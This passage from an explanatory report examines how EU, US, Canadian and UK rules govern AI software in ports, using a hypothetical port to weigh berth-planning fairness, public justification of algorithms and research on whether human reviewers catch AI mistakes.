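- **Data quality.** It would check that its training and test data suited the program's purpose. If the program does not learn from data, as an ordinary optimiser does not, the rule covers only the test data.
- **Documentation.** It would write technical documents from which a regulator could judge compliance, and instructions that told the terminal about the program's accuracy and limits.
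- **Logs.** The program would record events automatically.
- **Accuracy and robustness.** It would have to perform consistently, cope with errors in its input and resist attack.

The supplier would also have to build in the human oversight features required by Article 14, run a quality management system, monitor the program after sale and report serious incidents. For most of these duties, a breach can bring a fine of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small companies.

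These duties are substantial, but they fall short for supporters of this view who expect an outsider to check the proof. According to the European Union, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that involve outside assessment bodies. A supplier of infrastructure software assesses itself and declares that it complies. A regulator can demand the documents later, but nobody independent has to test the software before a port uses it.

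Suppliers also lack agreed ways to show that they comply. A company that follows the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The European standards bodies missed their April and August 2025 deadlines for these standards, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service has since updated. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still developing the others. A quality management standard covers how a supplier organises its work and does not set an acceptable error for an estimated arrival time.

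Two articles also treat infrastructure differently, and the Digital Omnibus left both in place. Article 27 requires public bodies and some private companies to assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before first using it, but exempts infrastructure systems. Article 49 requires providers to register infrastructure systems in national registers and most other Annex III systems in an EU database, much of which is public. There is a good security reason not to publish a list of the programs that protect a country's power grid, but a less detailed public register could still have shown customers which suppliers had declared compliance.

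A port can also take on a supplier's duties by accident. If Harnmouth bought a general-purpose program and changed its purpose so that it became high-risk, the port would count as the provider. The original supplier would have to cooperate by giving the port technical documents, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. The supplier could avoid this duty by clearly stating beforehand that customers must not turn the program into a high-risk system, and most suppliers will probably say so in their instructions.

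### Voluntary duties in the United States

In November 2024, the US Department of Homeland Security published a broader but weaker framework, the *Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure*. According to Morrison Foerster, it was the first AI framework specifically for American critical infrastructure, and all of its recommendations are voluntary. It covers three kinds of danger: attacks that use AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or implementation of AI systems. An arrival forecast that is wrong in fog would fall under the third, even if the forecasting system had no safety function.

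The framework divides responsibility among five groups:

- Cloud and computing providers should check their supply chains, test their systems, manage vulnerabilities and encrypt data.
- AI developers should test for bias, failure modes and security weaknesses, and support independent assessments of models that pose heightened risks to infrastructure.
- Infrastructure owners and operators should secure their AI systems and be open with the public about how they use them.
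- Civil society, which includes universities, unions and non-profit organisations, forms the fourth group.
- The public sector is the fifth.

Each group's tasks come under five headings: secure environments, responsible design, data governance, safe deployment, and monitoring of performance and impact.

For Harnmouth, the most useful part is probably the inclusion of cloud companies. If the arrival forecast runs on rented computers and the cloud provider has an outage, the forecast's supplier may be as helpless as the port. EU cybersecurity rules can apply to a cloud provider, but the AI Act's main duties fall on the provider and deployer of the AI system. The proposed independent assessments would also help, since the AI Act does not require them for infrastructure software.

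The framework is voluntary, however. The department developed it with an advisory board it had set up in response to President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. The revocation removed some of the framework's political support but cancelled no legal duties, because the framework had not created any. Shortly before Trump took office, Morrison Foerster suggested that companies might adopt the recommendations on their own and turn them into an industry standard. Even then, a supplier that ignored them would face no automatic penalty.

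The department built on the AI Risk Management Framework that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, published in 2023. NIST's framework is also voluntary, and it is more general because it is meant for organisations of every kind. They can write "profiles" that adapt it to a sector or a particular use. A profile for port software might state how large an error in an arrival forecast is tolerable at different distances from port, how the supplier should measure the error, and who has to act when it grows.

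### Whether the EU's scope is too narrow

The case for a narrow scope is partly about cost. The European Union found that preparing for the Act was more burdensome than expected. It also narrowed the definition of a safety component because it feared that the old one would classify more systems as high-risk than the risks justified. Suppose compliance costs a supplier €200,000. A supplier with 50 ports as customers could recover that by charging each €4,000, but a young company with two customers would have to charge each €100,000. A wide scope could drive such companies out of the market and leave ports dependent on a few large suppliers.

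Existing safeguards are another reason for a narrow scope. In one of the European Commission's examples, AI predicts when a gas pipeline will need maintenance, while safety systems work independently of it. If the prediction is wrong, those systems should still prevent an accident. A port has comparable protection when a pilot is on board and the harbour master can radio the ship. Supporters of a narrow scope can also argue that regulators with few AI specialists should spend their time on systems that can injure somebody directly.

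Critics can answer that a safeguard may rely on the system it is supposed to check. If the pilot, the tug crews and the berth planner all work from the same forecast, none of them will notice its error. The Commission's grid example has the same weakness, because a faulty forecast could mislead people inside and outside the grid company at once. Requiring a direct link to harm is a convenient legal test, but it can miss accidents that begin with several people making reasonable decisions from the same wrong number.

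The sector list is harder to defend than the function test. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk under Annex III, partly because a malfunction could obstruct ambulances or cause collisions. AI that did similar work for ships in a narrow channel would fall outside it, even if a failure could cause a collision involving a gas carrier. Maritime safety law would still apply to the port, but it would not require the supplier to test the system, document it or report its failures to a regulator.

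A reasonable change would be to add ports and waterways to the list while keeping a strict test of function. The list would then cover a program that controls ship movements or checks where dangerous cargo may lie, but not one that estimates when a ship will arrive. Suppliers of ordinary forecasts would face no added costs. The change would not help the small ship's owner in decision B, because the European Commission does not count a purely financial loss as a danger to health, safety or property. Decision C would also stay outside the list, since a poor growth forecast wastes money but puts nobody in immediate danger.

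Meanwhile, ports can ask for more than the law requires. Harnmouth's terminal operator could make the AI Act's high-risk requirements a condition of its next software purchase. The European Commission expects some organisations to do this for governance or liability reasons, whether or not a government has identified them as critical. Several small ports could write the same condition into a joint tender, which would be harder for a supplier to refuse. The ports would have to enforce the condition themselves, though, and would need someone who could judge the supplier's test results.

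## The view that public bodies must justify AI to the people it affects

A haulier whose truck reaches Harnmouth a day before its container has no contract with the terminal and few grounds for complaint under port safety law or the AI Act. People who live beside the port or work in it are often in the same position. Some critics of government algorithms argue that a public body should have to justify an AI tool publicly to the people it affects before using it.

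### Who bears the cost of a plan

A berth plan determines whose ship waits, and so who pays for the extra hours of crew and fuel. Ships at anchor usually keep some engines running, so people living nearest the anchorage breathe more exhaust when the queue grows. A crane plan affects which shifts get work, and a new berth may bring jobs to one district and lorry traffic to another.

Engineers can check whether a forecast is accurate and whether two dangerous cargoes lie side by side, but they cannot determine by testing the software whether a small ship should wait 15 hours so that a large one can leave on time. Supporters of this view think that the owners of both ships should hear the reasons for that choice and be able to object.

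The argument is most persuasive when a public body makes the decision, since it uses public money or legal powers. A private terminal operator could reply that it may favour its best customer, as a hotel might. That reply is weaker in Harnmouth, which has only one container terminal, because a shipping line with customers in the town can't easily take its ship elsewhere.

### Green's case against relying on human review

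Ben Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 documents, including laws, official guidance and manuals, that call for people to oversee algorithms in government. Green, then at the University of Michigan, sorted them by what they require:

- 20 restrict decisions that an algorithm makes "solely" by itself.
- 14 emphasise that staff have discretion to depart from its advice.
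- 7 require human involvement to be "meaningful".

An agency can avoid a restriction on solely automated decisions by having someone click "approve". None of the seven policies that ask for meaningful human involvement defines it precisely. Giving staff discretion to overrule an algorithm helps only if they overrule it when it is wrong and follow it when it is right, and Green concludes from the experimental evidence that people usually do this badly.

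Green's second objection is that a weak safeguard can make a bad tool look acceptable. In Detroit, police arrested a man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him. The companies behind the system blamed the people who used it, and the police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, although he had admitted the system was wrong 96 percent of the time. He and the companies had far more control over the choice of system than the detective on the case. Members of Nautilus International, a maritime union, have a similar worry about AI on ships, according to MarineLink's *Algorithm Accountability* (2025). One said seafarers could take the blame when the technology or the company was at fault.

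Green would make agencies justify a tool in two stages. In the first, the agency writes a report showing that the algorithm suits the decision. Green would ban some uses outright, however accurate the tool. For the rest, the agency considers how far the decision needs human discretion and how well the algorithm has performed in rigorous tests. Green thinks machine learning may suit pure prediction, but not decisions that weigh a prediction against other factors. By that standard, forecasting arrivals is a much better use of machine learning than ranking competing ships.

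The report must also show that the human review works. Developers would first test it in a laboratory with ordinary people, then with the staff who will do the job, and the agency would keep monitoring it afterwards. At Harnmouth, planners might review 50 old berth plans, ten with a deliberate error, such as a ship assigned to a closed berth. If they caught only four of the ten errors, the port could not cite their approval as a safeguard.

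In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report, and the agency may not use the algorithm until they approve it. Green's model for cities is an ordinance that Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed in 2018. City departments there must publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use, discuss it at an open meeting and get the city council's approval. None of the policies Green surveyed required agencies to get public approval or to test people and the algorithm together before use.

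Most of Green's evidence comes from courts, policing and welfare, where officials judge individuals. Human review may work better in ports, because a harbour master finds out within hours whether a forecast was right, whereas a judge who detains someone never learns what that person would have done if released. The EU's data protection supervisor is also less pessimistic than Green. It says in its checklist (EDPS, 2026) that how well oversight works depends on how an organisation designs and implements it, and it asks for more robust arrangements where the risk is high. But an organisation can't know whether its arrangements are good enough until it has tested them.

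### Canada's impact assessment

Canada's federal government has a rule that resembles Green's first stage. Under the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, a department must complete an algorithmic impact assessment and publish the results before it puts an automated decision system into service. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the rule applies even if the system only advises an officer who makes the final decision, and it protects businesses as well as individuals.

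The assessment is a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk and 41 about measures to reduce it, as the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* explains. The questions cover health, economic interests, the environment, and how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The answers produce a score, which places the system at one of four levels:

| Level | Impact | Share of the maximum score |
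|---|---|---|
| I | Little or none | 0 to 25% |
| II | Moderate | 26 to 50% |
| III | High | 51 to 75% |
| IV | Very high | 76 to 100% |

Suppose a berth program scores 90 of the 169 risk points, or 53 percent, which puts it at Level III. If the department also earns at least 80 percent of the 75 points for reducing risk, the program's risk score falls by 15 percent, to 76.5. That is 45 percent of the risk points, which moves the program down to Level II, where the requirements are lighter.

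Consultation is worth only 10 of those 75 points, so a department that consults nobody could still earn 65, more than the 60 it needs for the reduction. The instructions also tell departments to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A department that has never looked into a risk can therefore get a lower score than one that has looked and found it.

Guidance from the Government of Canada (2025) requires peer review of systems at Levels II to IV, with at least one expert at Levels II and III. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* reports that the directive was amended in June 2025 to strengthen senior officials' accountability and improve testing and monitoring. A shipping company can read the published assessment, but it has no vote on whether the department may use the system.

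### The UK's transparency records

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard is less demanding. A public body publishes a record of what a tool does, which decisions it is used for and how the body made sure it was suitable, but the standard does not include a risk score.

The UK government made algorithmic transparency records mandatory for its departments in February 2024. Its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) limits the duty to tools that deal directly with the public or significantly influence a decision with "public effect". Public effect includes economic effects on organisations, so a berth program could qualify if a department ran it. In May 2025, the Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) counted 26 recent records from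 central government and its agencies, and 10 from devolved and local government.

### Which port bodies these rules reach

Neither country's rules apply widely in ports. The Canadian directive binds about 97 federal institutions, which it defines by reference to the Financial Administration Act. The Government of Canada's *Canada Marine Act* (1998) exempts port authorities from most of that act, so the directive probably does not bind them, even though they are agents of the Crown. A 2024 proposal in the Government of Canada's *Overview 4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* would have extended the directive to more organisations, but the scope guide of June 2025 still gives the figure of 97.

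| Body | Canada's directive | UK standard |
|---|---|---|
| Transport ministry | Covered for decisions about particular clients | Covered for decisions with public effect |
| Port authority | Probably not covered | Mandatory only if it is a central government agency that serves the public |
| Publicly owned port company | Probably not covered | Usually voluntary |
| Private terminal operator | Not covered | Not covered |

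The UK recommends its standard to the wider public sector, so a port owned by a city could publish a record voluntarily.

Both sets of rules also leave out most long-range forecasts. The Canadian directive excludes decisions that do not directly affect a client's rights, interests or privileges. The UK policy lists forecasts of future energy, road and rail use as examples of tools it does not cover, because they do not lead to decisions about individuals. A forecast of port traffic would probably be excluded for the same reason, even if a ministry used it to justify spending hundreds of millions on a quay.

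### How an optimiser can keep one ship waiting

Results can be unfair even when penalties are equal. Suppose a terminal's program minimises total waiting time and counts every ship's hours equally. A small line has one ship, which needs 10 hours at the berth because it is so short that only one crane can work on it. A large line has five ships, each of which takes four cranes and needs 4 hours.

The small ship and the first large ship arrive at midnight, when the only berth is free. The other large ships arrive at 4:00, 8:00, 12:00 and 16:00. At midnight, the program can make the small ship wait 4 hours or the large one wait 10, so it puts the large one first. It makes the same choice each time another large ship arrives, so the small ship doesn't berth until 20:00.

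If the same ships call every week, the small line loses 20 hours each time and the large line loses none, even though nobody set the program to favour the large line. A planner who checks the plans one at a time will find each one reasonable.

The terminal could cap how long any ship waits, so that the program looks for the lowest total only among plans that meet the cap.

| Cap on any ship's wait | Small ship waits | Large line's ships wait | Total |
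|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 hours | None | 20 hours |
| 12 hours | 12 hours | Two wait 10 hours each | 32 hours |
| 10 hours | 8 hours | Three wait 10 hours each | 38 hours |

With a 12-hour cap, the small ship berths at noon, after three of the large ships. Its wait falls by 8 hours, but total waiting rises by 12 hours. No plan could meet a 9-hour cap, because the small ship would have to berth by 8:00 and would then delay each remaining large ship by 10 hours. So the terminal also needs a rule for busy days when no plan meets the cap.

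The large line can object to counting ships instead of containers. If each crane moves 30 containers an hour, the small ship carries 300 containers and each large one 480. The cargo then waits a total of 6,000 container-hours without a cap and 13,200 with the 12-hour cap. The choice between counting ships and counting containers therefore largely settles the dispute before the program runs. Supporters of public justification want people to argue about such choices openly.

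A cap on each visit also doesn't stop the same line from being delayed most over time. Under the 12-hour cap, the small line still has the longest wait every week. To share delay more evenly, the program would have to keep a running total of each line's delay and give some priority to the line with the highest total. That would be harder to explain, and the lines could dispute the totals too.

### What dockworkers have won

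Dockworkers on the US East and Gulf Coasts already have a say over new technology through a contract between their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), and the United States Maritime Alliance (USMX), which represents employers. The contract runs from October 2024 to September 2030 and covers about 35 ports, according to The Maritime Executive's *ILA Members Ratify 6-Year Contract with Accommodations for Technology*.

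The union's president, Harold Daggett, claimed "full protection against automation" in the ILA's *International Longshoremen's Association and United States Maritime Alliance Officially Sign Historic Six-Year* announcement. The text of USMX's *Master Contract* is more of a compromise. It bans fully automated terminals and container-handling equipment, which it defines as "devoid of human interaction", and remotely operated ship-to-shore cranes. Employers can introduce other technology if they follow a procedure:

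1. Before buying the equipment or software, the employer writes to a joint committee and the local union, describing the effects on safety, productivity and staffing.
2. The local parties have 120 days to negotiate.
3. If they fail, the committee has 30 days to settle the remaining issues.
4. Any issue it can't settle goes to an arbitrator, whose decision is binding.

The union can later demand that an auditor chosen by both sides check whether the technology performs as the employer said it would. A terminal that breaks the rules pays $10,000 a day into a local fund for dockworkers, and if it refuses to acknowledge the violation, the union may withhold labour.

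The committee's two heads could agree to skip the procedure for a berth program that changed nobody's job, but probably not for one that took over clerks' work of locating and tracking containers.

This private contract comes closer to Bovens's definition of accountability than either government's rules. The employer has to explain itself, the union can question the explanation and have somebody check it, and there are consequences. But the contract protects only dockworkers. If a program saved jobs by sending more trucks past a school, the union would have no particular reason to object.

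### Bias in maritime data

A program can also treat people unfairly because of the data it learned from. MarineLink reports two cases described by David King Boison, an AI consultant and senior fellow at a maritime affairs centre in Ghana. In 2022, the Kenyan port of Mombasa tried a congestion tool calibrated on data from European ports. It repeatedly underestimated how long trucks would take because it did not account for informal queues at the gate or delays at the border. In Lagos, Nigeria, AI customs tools delayed importers and exporters by putting goods in the wrong categories, partly because of inconsistent language in the data.

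These accounts come from one expert, and MarineLink gives no error rates or official findings for either port. If the accounts are accurate, the tools were poorly suited to local conditions, which is a more ordinary failure than discrimination between shipping lines.

Boison's other examples are hypothetical. Routing programs could avoid West African ports because they predict delays there, and inspection programs could flag more ships from poorer countries because of biased records. The inspection bias could reinforce itself, since inspectors who board more ships from one country will find more faults on its ships, which then enter the records. Port authorities could check for this by inspecting some ships at random and comparing the results.

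### Secrecy, security, delay and gaming

Terminal operators have good reasons not to publish everything, since a penalty may reveal what a shipping line pays for priority. Under the UK policy, public bodies may withhold commercially sensitive information but should not do so too readily, and suppliers who sell to government should expect some openness. A port could publish its general rules and let an independent auditor see the penalties in confidence. The auditor could then report, for example, that one line's ships waited four hours longer than similar ships, without revealing any contract.

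A public record of an AI system can leave out security-sensitive details, such as the location of a gas carrier or the layout of a control system. The UK expects that public bodies will usually be able to publish something. Canada exempts national security systems from its directive but encourages departments to follow as much of it as they safely can.

Delay is a more serious objection. The steps in the dock contract can take 210 days, plus the time for arbitration, and a supplier may have updated its software several times by then. To limit delays, a port could seek approval for the program's purpose, its main rules and the limits on its authority, rather than hold a public hearing on every berth plan. It would seek new approval only when the purpose, rules or limits changed. Canada similarly requires a review of an assessment when a system's functions or scope change, but not after routine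 maintenance.

Published rules can also be gamed. If the 12-hour clock started when a captain declared that his ship had arrived, some captains would declare early. Starting it when AIS signals place the ship at the pilot station would be harder to manipulate, though a line could still send its ship early to wait at anchor, which would burn more fuel. Keeping the exact cap secret would make gaming harder, but a ship's owner could not then tell whether the terminal had broken its own rule.

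Some people prefer an appeal after the decision, because it delays nothing. Green points out that this puts the burden on people the decision has already harmed, many of whom lack the knowledge or means to complain. A shipping line has lawyers, but a haulier with two trucks probably won't spend a week appealing over a lost morning. An appeal works better if it is cheap, if a hauliers' association can bring it for its members, and if the reviewer can rerun the program with different penalties. The reviewer can do this only if somebody has kept the data, which depends on who controls the port's records.

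### What Harnmouth would have to justify

The port authority would justify the forecast beforehand, because the harbour master couldn't hold a consultation at 2:00 a.m. about pilots and tugs (decision A). It would also publish the forecast's errors every year, broken down by distance and type of ship. If the supplier trained the model mostly on large container ships, the forecast may be worse for small ones, whose owners would then wait more often for pilots. The port would also publish its rule for which ship gets a pilot when only one is rested.

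The berth dispute (decision B) produces the clearest complaint, but the decision belongs to a private company. Harnmouth's port authority could make the company answerable for it by requiring public berthing rules and a confidential audit in the lease. The small ship's owner would then learn whether his 15-hour wait came from a rule that applied to everyone or from a penalty set for his rival. He might still lose, because the port could reasonably decide, after hearing both sides, that a ship carrying more cargo should go first.

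Building the new berth (decision C) suits this view best, although the Canadian and UK rules would probably not cover it. The port authority and the ministry are public bodies, and the neighbours will live with the result for decades. The two bodies could publish the alternative growth forecasts, with the queues and lorry traffic expected under each, and put the case to an elected body.

Public approval would not make the forecast more accurate. A town that wants the construction jobs may accept 5 percent, and people who would pay less tax without the quay are unlikely to attend the meeting. But auditors could later see which objections the ministry had heard and rejected.

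## Whether human reviewers catch AI mistakes

A Harnmouth planner's right to reject the berth program's plans protects the port if she usually notices the program's mistakes. Otherwise, it mainly determines who takes the blame. The named-person view relies on her for every decision, while graded authority relies on her only for the dangerous ones, where a missed mistake would do the most harm. Others want suppliers to prove that their software works, partly in case she misses a mistake. Green would not let a public body count her as a safeguard until it had tested her. Article 14 of the AI Act doesn't settle whether she will catch mistakes, because a person who is able to spot an error may still miss it.

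Gaube and colleagues distinguish three meanings of effective oversight, from the least demanding to the most. Handover means that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches its limits. Error detection means noticing a bad output and deciding whether to override it. Synergy means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone, which requires the person to leave good outputs as they are. A planner who can assign berths by hand during a power cut is good at handover, but she may still approve bad plans when the system is working normally.

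### Five bad plans in a hundred

Suppose the program produces 100 plans a week and 5 of them are seriously wrong. If planners catch 60 percent of the bad plans, 2 a week get through, or 100 over 50 weeks. If they catch 30 percent, 3.5 a week get through, or 175 over the same period.

A planner could catch every bad plan by rejecting all plans, but then the program would be useless. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls accepting incorrect advice over-reliance and rejecting correct advice under-reliance. Both cause problems. For example, a suspicious planner might reject 60 percent of the bad plans but also 10 percent of the 95 good ones, while a trusting planner might reject 30 percent of the bad plans and 2 percent of the good ones. In this example, each needless rejection delays ships by a total of 2 hours.

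| Reviewer | Bad plans that get through | Good plans rejected | Weekly delay if a bad plan costs 20 hours | Weekly delay if a bad plan costs 5 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 5 | 0 | 100 hours | 25 hours |
| Suspicious planner | 2 | 9.5 | 59 hours | 29 hours |
| Trusting planner | 3.5 | 1.9 | 73.8 hours | 21.3 hours |

The suspicious planner saves the most time when a bad plan causes a 20-hour delay. If the delay is only 5 hours, her reviews lead to more delay than having no reviewer, even though she catches twice as many errors as her trusting colleague. A terminal that judged its planners only by the errors they caught would overlook this added delay. The table also leaves out injuries, which a port can't sensibly trade against hours of delay.

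Better software can help as much as better reviewers. If the supplier cut the number of bad plans from 5 to 2, a planner who caught only 30 percent of them would let 1.4 through, fewer than the suspicious planner does now. But planners who rarely see errors may stop looking for them, so they could catch a smaller share as the software improves.

Adding a second reviewer could reduce the number of bad plans that get through. If two planners each caught 60 percent of the bad plans independently, both would miss only 16 percent, or 0.8 bad plans a week. But each may relax because the other is checking, in which case more would get through.

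### Students in a simulated cockpit

Much of the evidence on automation bias comes from aviation. In one of the best-known experiments, published by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick in 1999, 80 students performed tasks like an airline pilot's on a computer. They kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, watched a set of gauges, and pressed a button whenever they passed certain points on a map. Half also had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

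*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which students had to respond to 100 events over eight trials, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid missed six events and gave a false instruction for another six. Students with the aid failed to respond to an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed (41 percent), compared with 0.18 (3 percent) for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six false instructions (65 percent), although the correct reading was on the same screen.

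Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) presented these results as a warning about cockpit design. But the students with the aid did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with about 84 for the students without it.

The aid alone was right about 88 of 100 events, and the students' supervision added less than one correct response per 100. The students corrected between five and six of the aid's 12 errors, but they also got about five of the 88 events wrong where its advice was correct.

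Skitka then tested three remedies on 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Adding the word "Verify" to each instruction made no difference. Neither did adding a second person, who helped watch for events while also doing multiplication problems. Telling students that they must verify every instruction did not help significantly either.

Only one kind of training helped, and only partly. Students taught about automation bias and how to guard against it followed an average of 2.59 of the six false instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events that the aid failed to report. This is discouraging for Harnmouth, because a ship missing from the forecast is the same kind of error.

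The pairs shared one screen and one set of tasks, so the experiment does not rule out that a second check could help if the second person hasn't seen the first person's answer. The EU's rule for remote biometric identification is closer to that kind of check.

Professional pilots did not do much better. In simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco, a warning system falsely announced an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots that five other indicators of fire were available. Aviation Today reports that nearly all of them shut down the engine anyway, and later wrote in a questionnaire that such a warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

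Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making professional pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors. The researchers noticed this only after the experiment, so careful pilots may simply feel more responsible. The experiment suggests that writing a port planner's name on every plan may not make her check it.

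### When a person and an AI do better together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. It measures differences in Hedges' g, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread in scores. A g of 0.2 is conventionally considered small and 0.5 medium.

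| Comparison | Hedges' g |
|---|---|
| Person with AI, against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Person with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 |
| The same, for decisions among fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, when the person alone beats the AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI alone beats the person alone | −0.54 |

People usually did better with AI than without it, but they usually did worse than a good AI working alone. One set of experiments in the collection used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 percent of the time, people alone 55 percent, and people with the AI 69 percent. In identifying birds, the AI alone was again right 73 percent of the time, but people alone were right 81 percent of the time and people with the AI 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also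 good at knowing when to distrust the AI.

The arrival forecast at Incheon, which was more accurate than the times ships declared, may resemble the hotel reviews. A harbour master who overrode it on instinct would probably make it worse. Berthing hazardous cargo may be more like identifying birds, because planners know rules that nobody has entered into the program. If so, a port should ask its planners to check berths against those missing rules, and leave the arrival times alone unless somebody has fresh information. Vaccaro and colleagues also favour dividing tasks this way, but only three of their experiments tried it, and the gain was not statistically significant.

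The results varied greatly between experiments. The experiments used measures such as accuracy, which may count a trivial mistake and a disastrous one equally. A port might reasonably accept slightly worse plans on average if its planners prevented one serious accident.

The experiments may also underestimate how much people can learn. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) responds to the meta-analysis by arguing that people who get no chance to learn cannot adapt how they work with an AI. Harbour masters get that chance because they see each ship arrive, but planners get less feedback because they rarely find out how the plans they rejected would have turned out.

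### Experts doing their own work

More recent studies suggest that experts are less likely than students to accept an AI's mistakes, at least in their own field. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine recruited people through an online marketplace for small paid jobs and gave them tasks such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. These participants knew little about the task and had an incentive to hurry. When experts did something close to their real job, the bias was much weaker or did not appear.

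*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists, found clear cases of automation bias at a rate of about 7 percent, meaning mistakes the specialists would have been unlikely to make without the AI. Time pressure did not make these mistakes more frequent, though it may have made them more severe. More often, the pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions that contradicted their first assessment, whether or not the AI was right.

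The pathologists' 7 percent isn't directly comparable to the students' 65 percent, because Skitka counted how often people obeyed a plainly false instruction, while the pathologists' figure covers only errors that the AI seems to have caused. Still, the two results point to different dangers, since an inexperienced planner may follow a bad plan and a veteran may reject a good one.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the public with people from West Point, the US military academy, on identification tasks. In an analysis of easy tasks where the AI gave wrong advice, the West Point group followed that advice significantly less often than the public did. This could be due to training, motivation or the kind of person who attends a military academy. Port planners differ from both groups, so the result may not apply to them.

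The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that automation bias persists with newer AI tools, including in medical diagnosis. The size and persistence of the bias seem to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are. A single detection rate for human reviewers is therefore of little use, and a port would have to measure its own.

### What control rooms can tell us so far

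Air traffic control does not yet provide long-term evidence on whether human reviewers catch AI mistakes, although having highly trained controllers who record almost everything would make it a good source. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) reports that no system in operation automates controllers' decisions. The nearest is ARGOS, a prototype from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, which relies more on fixed rules than on modern AI. Controllers have therefore not used such a system for years, as they would need to do to become complacent about it or learn its faults.

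In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct aircraft in a simulated sector and commented aloud. The display marked the aircraft each agent was taking into account. At one point Hawk treated a faster aircraft catching up with a slower one as a risk. The controllers saw that the gap was closing at only 12 knots, which one of them called "basically nothing", and judged Hawk too cautious.

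Real controllers caught this mistake, and the display helped them. But the study was qualitative and does not report the share of errors they noticed. An overcautious agent's mistake also appears on the screen. If Hawk had ignored an aircraft that mattered, nothing would have marked it, and the controllers would have had to notice that the marking was missing.

*DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB* (Zieger and Richta, 2025) describes a pilot project at the company that manages Germany's rail network. Software recommends how dispatchers should resolve conflicts between trains, such as which of two delayed trains goes first. The company wants the software to help most when conflicts pile up, which is also when dispatchers have the least time to check its recommendations. During the pilot, the recommendations appeared separately from the main control system. Putting them into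 that system will save work, but it could also make dispatchers more likely to accept them without thinking.

GridOptions, a control-room tool for power grids, shows operators several plans at once. Leyli-abadi and colleagues argue that this reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI. The idea is sensible, but they give no figures on how many bad options operators reject. There appears to be no comparable published experiment for vessel traffic services, and no port seems to have published a study of how often its planners override AI plans and whether they were right to do so.

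### Managers who adjust forecasts

The best field evidence comes from companies that forecast sales. For *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (2009), Robert Fildes and colleagues collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. A computer produced each initial forecast, which the company's planners could change. Their changes improved accuracy on average in three of the four companies.

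Large adjustments to a forecast tended to improve it more, while small ones often made it worse. Raising a forecast was much less likely to help than lowering it, and it was more often a move in the wrong direction. Fildes and colleagues saw this as a sign of optimism among planners.

A plausible explanation is that people make large changes when they have information the computer lacks, such as that a big customer is leaving, while they may make small ones because they feel they ought to contribute. A harbour master who moves a tanker's forecast by 90 minutes because the captain has reported engine trouble is using new information, but one who takes five minutes off because the forecast looks a bit late probably isn't. The port would lose little by asking harbour masters to give a reason for any change or leave the forecast alone.

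The optimism matters more for the new berth, because a port authority that wants to build has a motive to raise the traffic forecast from 4 percent to 5, and upward changes were less reliable than downward ones. The ministry could ask for both the original and adjusted forecasts, and the reason for the difference.

These results are more encouraging than those of most laboratory studies, since the planners knew their products and improved the forecasts in most of the companies. But the companies used ordinary forecasting software, and correcting a sales figure is easier than finding the error in a finished berth plan. The study is also 17 years old. Its pattern is still a reasonable starting point for a port, which can easily check it against its own records.

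### What overseers do with their time

*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, October 2025) reports on workshops in which 12 people oversaw an AI that graded student tests. All of them had graded such tests themselves. Each had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer.

Most participants began by regrading every answer and comparing their result with the AI's, but they soon saw that they couldn't finish. Some were frustrated because the AI seemed to have made extra work for them, and others felt useless or bored. One participant from a psychology group said that she still had to read and assess everything, so there was no gain.

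Participants then chose which of the AI's marks to check. Some looked at extreme cases, such as answers with full marks or none, because they expected the AI to be weakest there. Others concentrated on students who had narrowly failed. Several groups considered checking whatever was easiest or most fun. People also preferred errors that were pleasant to correct. One participant felt bad about taking away undeserved marks, while another was happier looking for students the AI had marked too harshly.

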